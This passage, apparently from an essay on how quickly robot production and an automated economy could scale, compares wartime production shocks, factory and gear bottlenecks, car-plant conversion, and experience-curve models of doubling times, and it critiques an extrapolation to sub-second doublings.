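| Small drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
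| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 16 months |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, and they apply the same multiplier to robots. Production of four-legged robots now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. After a shock, that factor would rise to between 3.2 and 5.1, and production would double every five to seven months. Their report gives doubling times of five to eight months for these robots and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

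A shock might not multiply the growth of robot production by the same factor as the growth of tank production. The doubling times in the last column, which range from five months to two and a half years, don't depend on that assumption. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth more to their buyers than any product in the table, but wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks.

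A second method is to ask what would run short. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant can take as little as six months. Until the first new plants open, output can't grow much faster than it does already.

Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operators. The floor area estimate is based on a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume the plant will make 6,000 a year, but it now makes 150 to 500. Their assumption is still reasonable, because car factories produce about as many vehicles per square foot.

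Precision gears are the scarcest component. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a gearbox called a reducer converts that speed into the force needed to lift a limb. The humanoid in the estimate uses six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else used any.

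The limit set by the supply of reducers is about ten times the humanoid production expected for 2026. If production kept doubling every seven months, it would reach that limit in two years. The limit could also rise by then, because reducer factories don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision of a chip plant. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could grow 10 to 30 times after a demand shock. But robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers each.

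If the shock came at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Production would start from about 200,000 a year, so reaching 5 to 10 million would mean doubling every six to eight months. More than 15 million a year would require unusual luck with gears.

### A billion robots from car factories

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives a much higher estimate, that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoids a year, perhaps within five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing around 1,500 kilograms each. If the factories produced half the total weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million a year.

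Comparing cars with robots by weight gives a generous figure, because much of a car is pressed steel, while a robot is packed with motors, gears and electronics. Other comparisons give lower figures.

| Basis of comparison | Robots a year if all car factories convert |
|---|---|
| Weight, with half the capacity lost | 840 million |
| Cost, if a robot costs $2,000 and a car $10,000 | 450 million |
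| Cost, if each costs $10,000 | 90 million |
| Factory floor area, at Epoch's densities | 80 million |

Todd estimates that a humanoid would cost $10,000 after a thousandfold increase in production, and thinks it could eventually cost $2,000. The floor-area figure may be too low, since a robot takes up less room than a car and designers could pack the lines more tightly. Even so, about 100 million robots a year seems more likely than a billion for the first few years after conversion.

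Making a billion robots a year would require 2,000 times as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the world now makes. If each robot had a two-kilowatt-hour battery, they would also need 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, equal to all of today's production.

The five-year timeline is also ambitious, because going from 10,000 robots a year, Todd's starting figure, to a billion takes 16.6 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. None of the wartime industries grew that fast. Todd says the expansion could take much longer, and that it would take 17 years if production doubled every year. He expects help from advanced AI, which he guesses could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in the past. His five-year estimate is best read as what might be possible with that help, if parts suppliers could keep up.

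### How long today's economy would take to double

In Part 2 of his series, Binder asks how soon a fully automated American economy could double, starting from the industries it has now. In his model of 71 industries, a planner decides each year how much each industry should produce and which ones should expand, without letting anyone's consumption fall.

Machinery and metals, a small part of output today, can double within months. Utilities (electricity, gas and water) are the slowest of the important industries to double, because they are already large and power stations need a lot of equipment relative to their output. Every other industry needs energy, so Binder uses the output of utilities to represent the size of the economy.

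| Output of utilities | Years, with plants used as now | Years, with plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These figures leave out construction lags. With realistic lags, the first doubling takes about four years even if plants run around the clock. If owners also reinvest only half of output and the lag is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. By then most of the machine-making industry is in place, and growth approaches its long-run rate.

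A simpler calculation explains why the first doubling takes several years. Suppose investors put a fixed share f of today's output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate g. If it takes capital worth κ years of output to match today's economy, the automated sector gets there after

T = ln(1 + gκ/f)/g

With g = 0.6 and κ = 2.5, the wait is 4.2 years if the starting investment is 13 percent of output and 12 years if it is 0.1 percent. Making the starting investment 130 times smaller therefore makes the wait only about three times as long.

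Binder's model has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight, with plants running around the clock. The model covers only the United States, but these figures are still far below Todd's billion a year. Binder's planner builds robots only as fast as there are machines and energy for them to use. He also finds that taking apart existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and much of the rest is housing. Converting car plants could therefore make robots plentiful quickly without speeding up the economy's first doubling much.

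### Experience curves

All of these estimates would change if robots became much cheaper as factories made more of them. An experience curve describes how the cost of a product falls each time cumulative production, the total ever made, doubles. If cost falls by a fraction L with each doubling, the number of doublings needed to halve it is

n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − L)

For solar panels, L has been about 20 percent, and Todd cites a range of 5 to 40 percent for other industries. The table applies these rates to a $100,000 robot. He considers ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase.

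| Fall in cost per doubling | Doublings to halve the cost | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 13.5 | $60,000 |
| 10 percent | 6.6 | $35,000 |
| 20 percent | 3.1 | $11,000 |
| 40 percent | 1.4 | $600 |

Humanoids are too new to have a reliable price curve. IDC's figures for 2025, $440 million of revenue from 18,000 robots, imply an average price of about $24,000. According to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), Smart Analytics Global expects revenue of about $1.6 billion from close to 60,000 robots in 2026, which would average about $27,000 each. The higher average doesn't mean that robots became more expensive to make, because the firms count differently and the average depends on the share of small models.

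A lower price matters if it means the same factories can make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar assume that when robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. From studies of other industries, they conclude that robots would probably become twice as easy to make after one to five doublings of their number. They use three, the figure for the economy as a whole, as their middle case. Some of their data, including the figure for the whole economy, measure cumulative spending on research instead of units produced, so they also assume that robot research doubles along with the robots.

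Suppose the stock of robots takes a year to double at first, which is close to the estimates for full automation with current technology. If the cost halves every three doublings, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on.

| Years since the start | Robots compared with the start | Time for each of the next three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 year |
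| 3 | 8 | 6 months |
| 4.5 | 64 | 3 months |
| 5.25 | 512 | 6.5 weeks |
| 5.6 | 4,096 | 3.3 weeks |
| 5.8 | 32,768 | 11 days |

The total time is 3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which stays below six years however many doublings there are. If costs fell smoothly instead of in steps, the limit would be 4.8 years. With stepped costs, the limit is ten years if each halving of cost takes five doublings, and two years if it takes one.

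No real stock can double infinitely often, so the pattern must end at some point. Costs that don't fall are enough to end it. If materials and energy make up a tenth of a robot's cost and never get cheaper, the growth rate can rise at most tenfold, and each doubling takes at least five weeks. Learning also takes calendar time. If engineers need a year to learn which parts wear out, they can't apply that knowledge to robots built during that year.

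Past products have not followed the pattern either. Solar panels became much cheaper, but according to Davidson and Hadshar, production still doubled only about every two years. Denain and Rivière find that production of drones and wheeled robots, which are also well past their early stages, is growing slightly slower than exponentially. But none of these products built the factories that made them, so a lower cost could speed up growth only by attracting more buyers. Under full automation, cost would affect growth more directly, but how strongly is unknown.

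### From one year to a few days

Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves to check whether robots could reach the doubling times of fruit flies and rats before running out of energy. Five percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. When Davidson and Hadshar wrote, people had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids, so production could grow by a factor of a billion.

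They then divide nine by the number of tenfold increases in production needed to cut the doubling time to a tenth. That number is also how many doublings of production it takes to halve the doubling time.

| Doublings of production per halving of cost | Fall in doubling time | Doubling time, starting from one year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^(9/5), or 63 times | 6 days |
| 3 | 10^(9/3), or 1,000 times | 9 hours |
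| 1 | 10^9, or a billion times | 0.03 seconds |

They round these to a few days, a few hours and less than a second, and conclude that robots could reach doubling times of days or weeks.

The last result is impossible. Light travels about 9,500 kilometres in 0.03 seconds, so the number of robots would double before a signal could get from one side of the Earth to the other. All three results come from the same formula, and the fastest curve is within the range that Davidson and Hadshar consider likely. The formula must therefore stop working at some point, but it doesn't show where, so the nine-hour result isn't more reliable just because it looks less absurd.

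Energy would stop the series well before the end. A 60-kilogram robot would take about 780 megajoules to make at steel's 13 megajoules per kilogram, and a real one would take more. Going from 50 trillion robots to 100 trillion would take 45 days if all the energy reserved for robots went into making more of them. Doublings could be faster earlier, when there were fewer robots to copy. On the slowest of the three curves, energy would become the limit at about 10 trillion robots, when they were doubling every nine days. The energy supply could therefore allow doubling in about a week, but not in hours near the end of the expansion.

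A lower cost doesn't necessarily mean a shorter building time. Denain and Rivière report, for example, that Chinese makers sell four-legged robots for over 90 percent less than the American company Boston Dynamics. But a company can cut its price by accepting a smaller profit, which doesn't make its machines work any faster. Even when production takes less equipment and labour, metal still needs time to cool and parts still need time to travel.

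The table uses the construction lag formula to show how much this matters. It starts with capital that would double in a year without any delay, then makes the capital cheaper while keeping the delay the same.

| Fall in cost | No delay | One-month delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 12.7 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 5 weeks | 54 days | 80 days |
| 100 times | 3.7 days | 15 days | 30 days |
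| 1,000 times | 9 hours | 7 days | 17 days |
| A billion times | 0.03 seconds | 1.4 days | 4 days |

With a three-month delay, a thousandfold fall in cost shortens the doubling time about 25-fold. For robots to double in a few days, their makers would also have to cut the delay to weeks, and an experience curve for cost doesn't predict whether they could.

Davidson and Hadshar caution that their calculation covers only robots. If some factories, machines or infrastructure had a slower experience curve and no good substitute, they would hold back everything else. Even on the same curve, costs would fall less in established industries, because their cumulative production would double fewer times. A hundred trillion 60-kilogram robots would weigh 6 trillion tonnes, roughly a hundred times all the steel people have ever made. The makers of humanoids would have doubled their cumulative production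 30 times, but steelmakers would have doubled theirs only six or seven times to supply the metal. If costs halved with every three doublings, humanoids would become a thousand times cheaper to make, and steel only four or five times cheaper.
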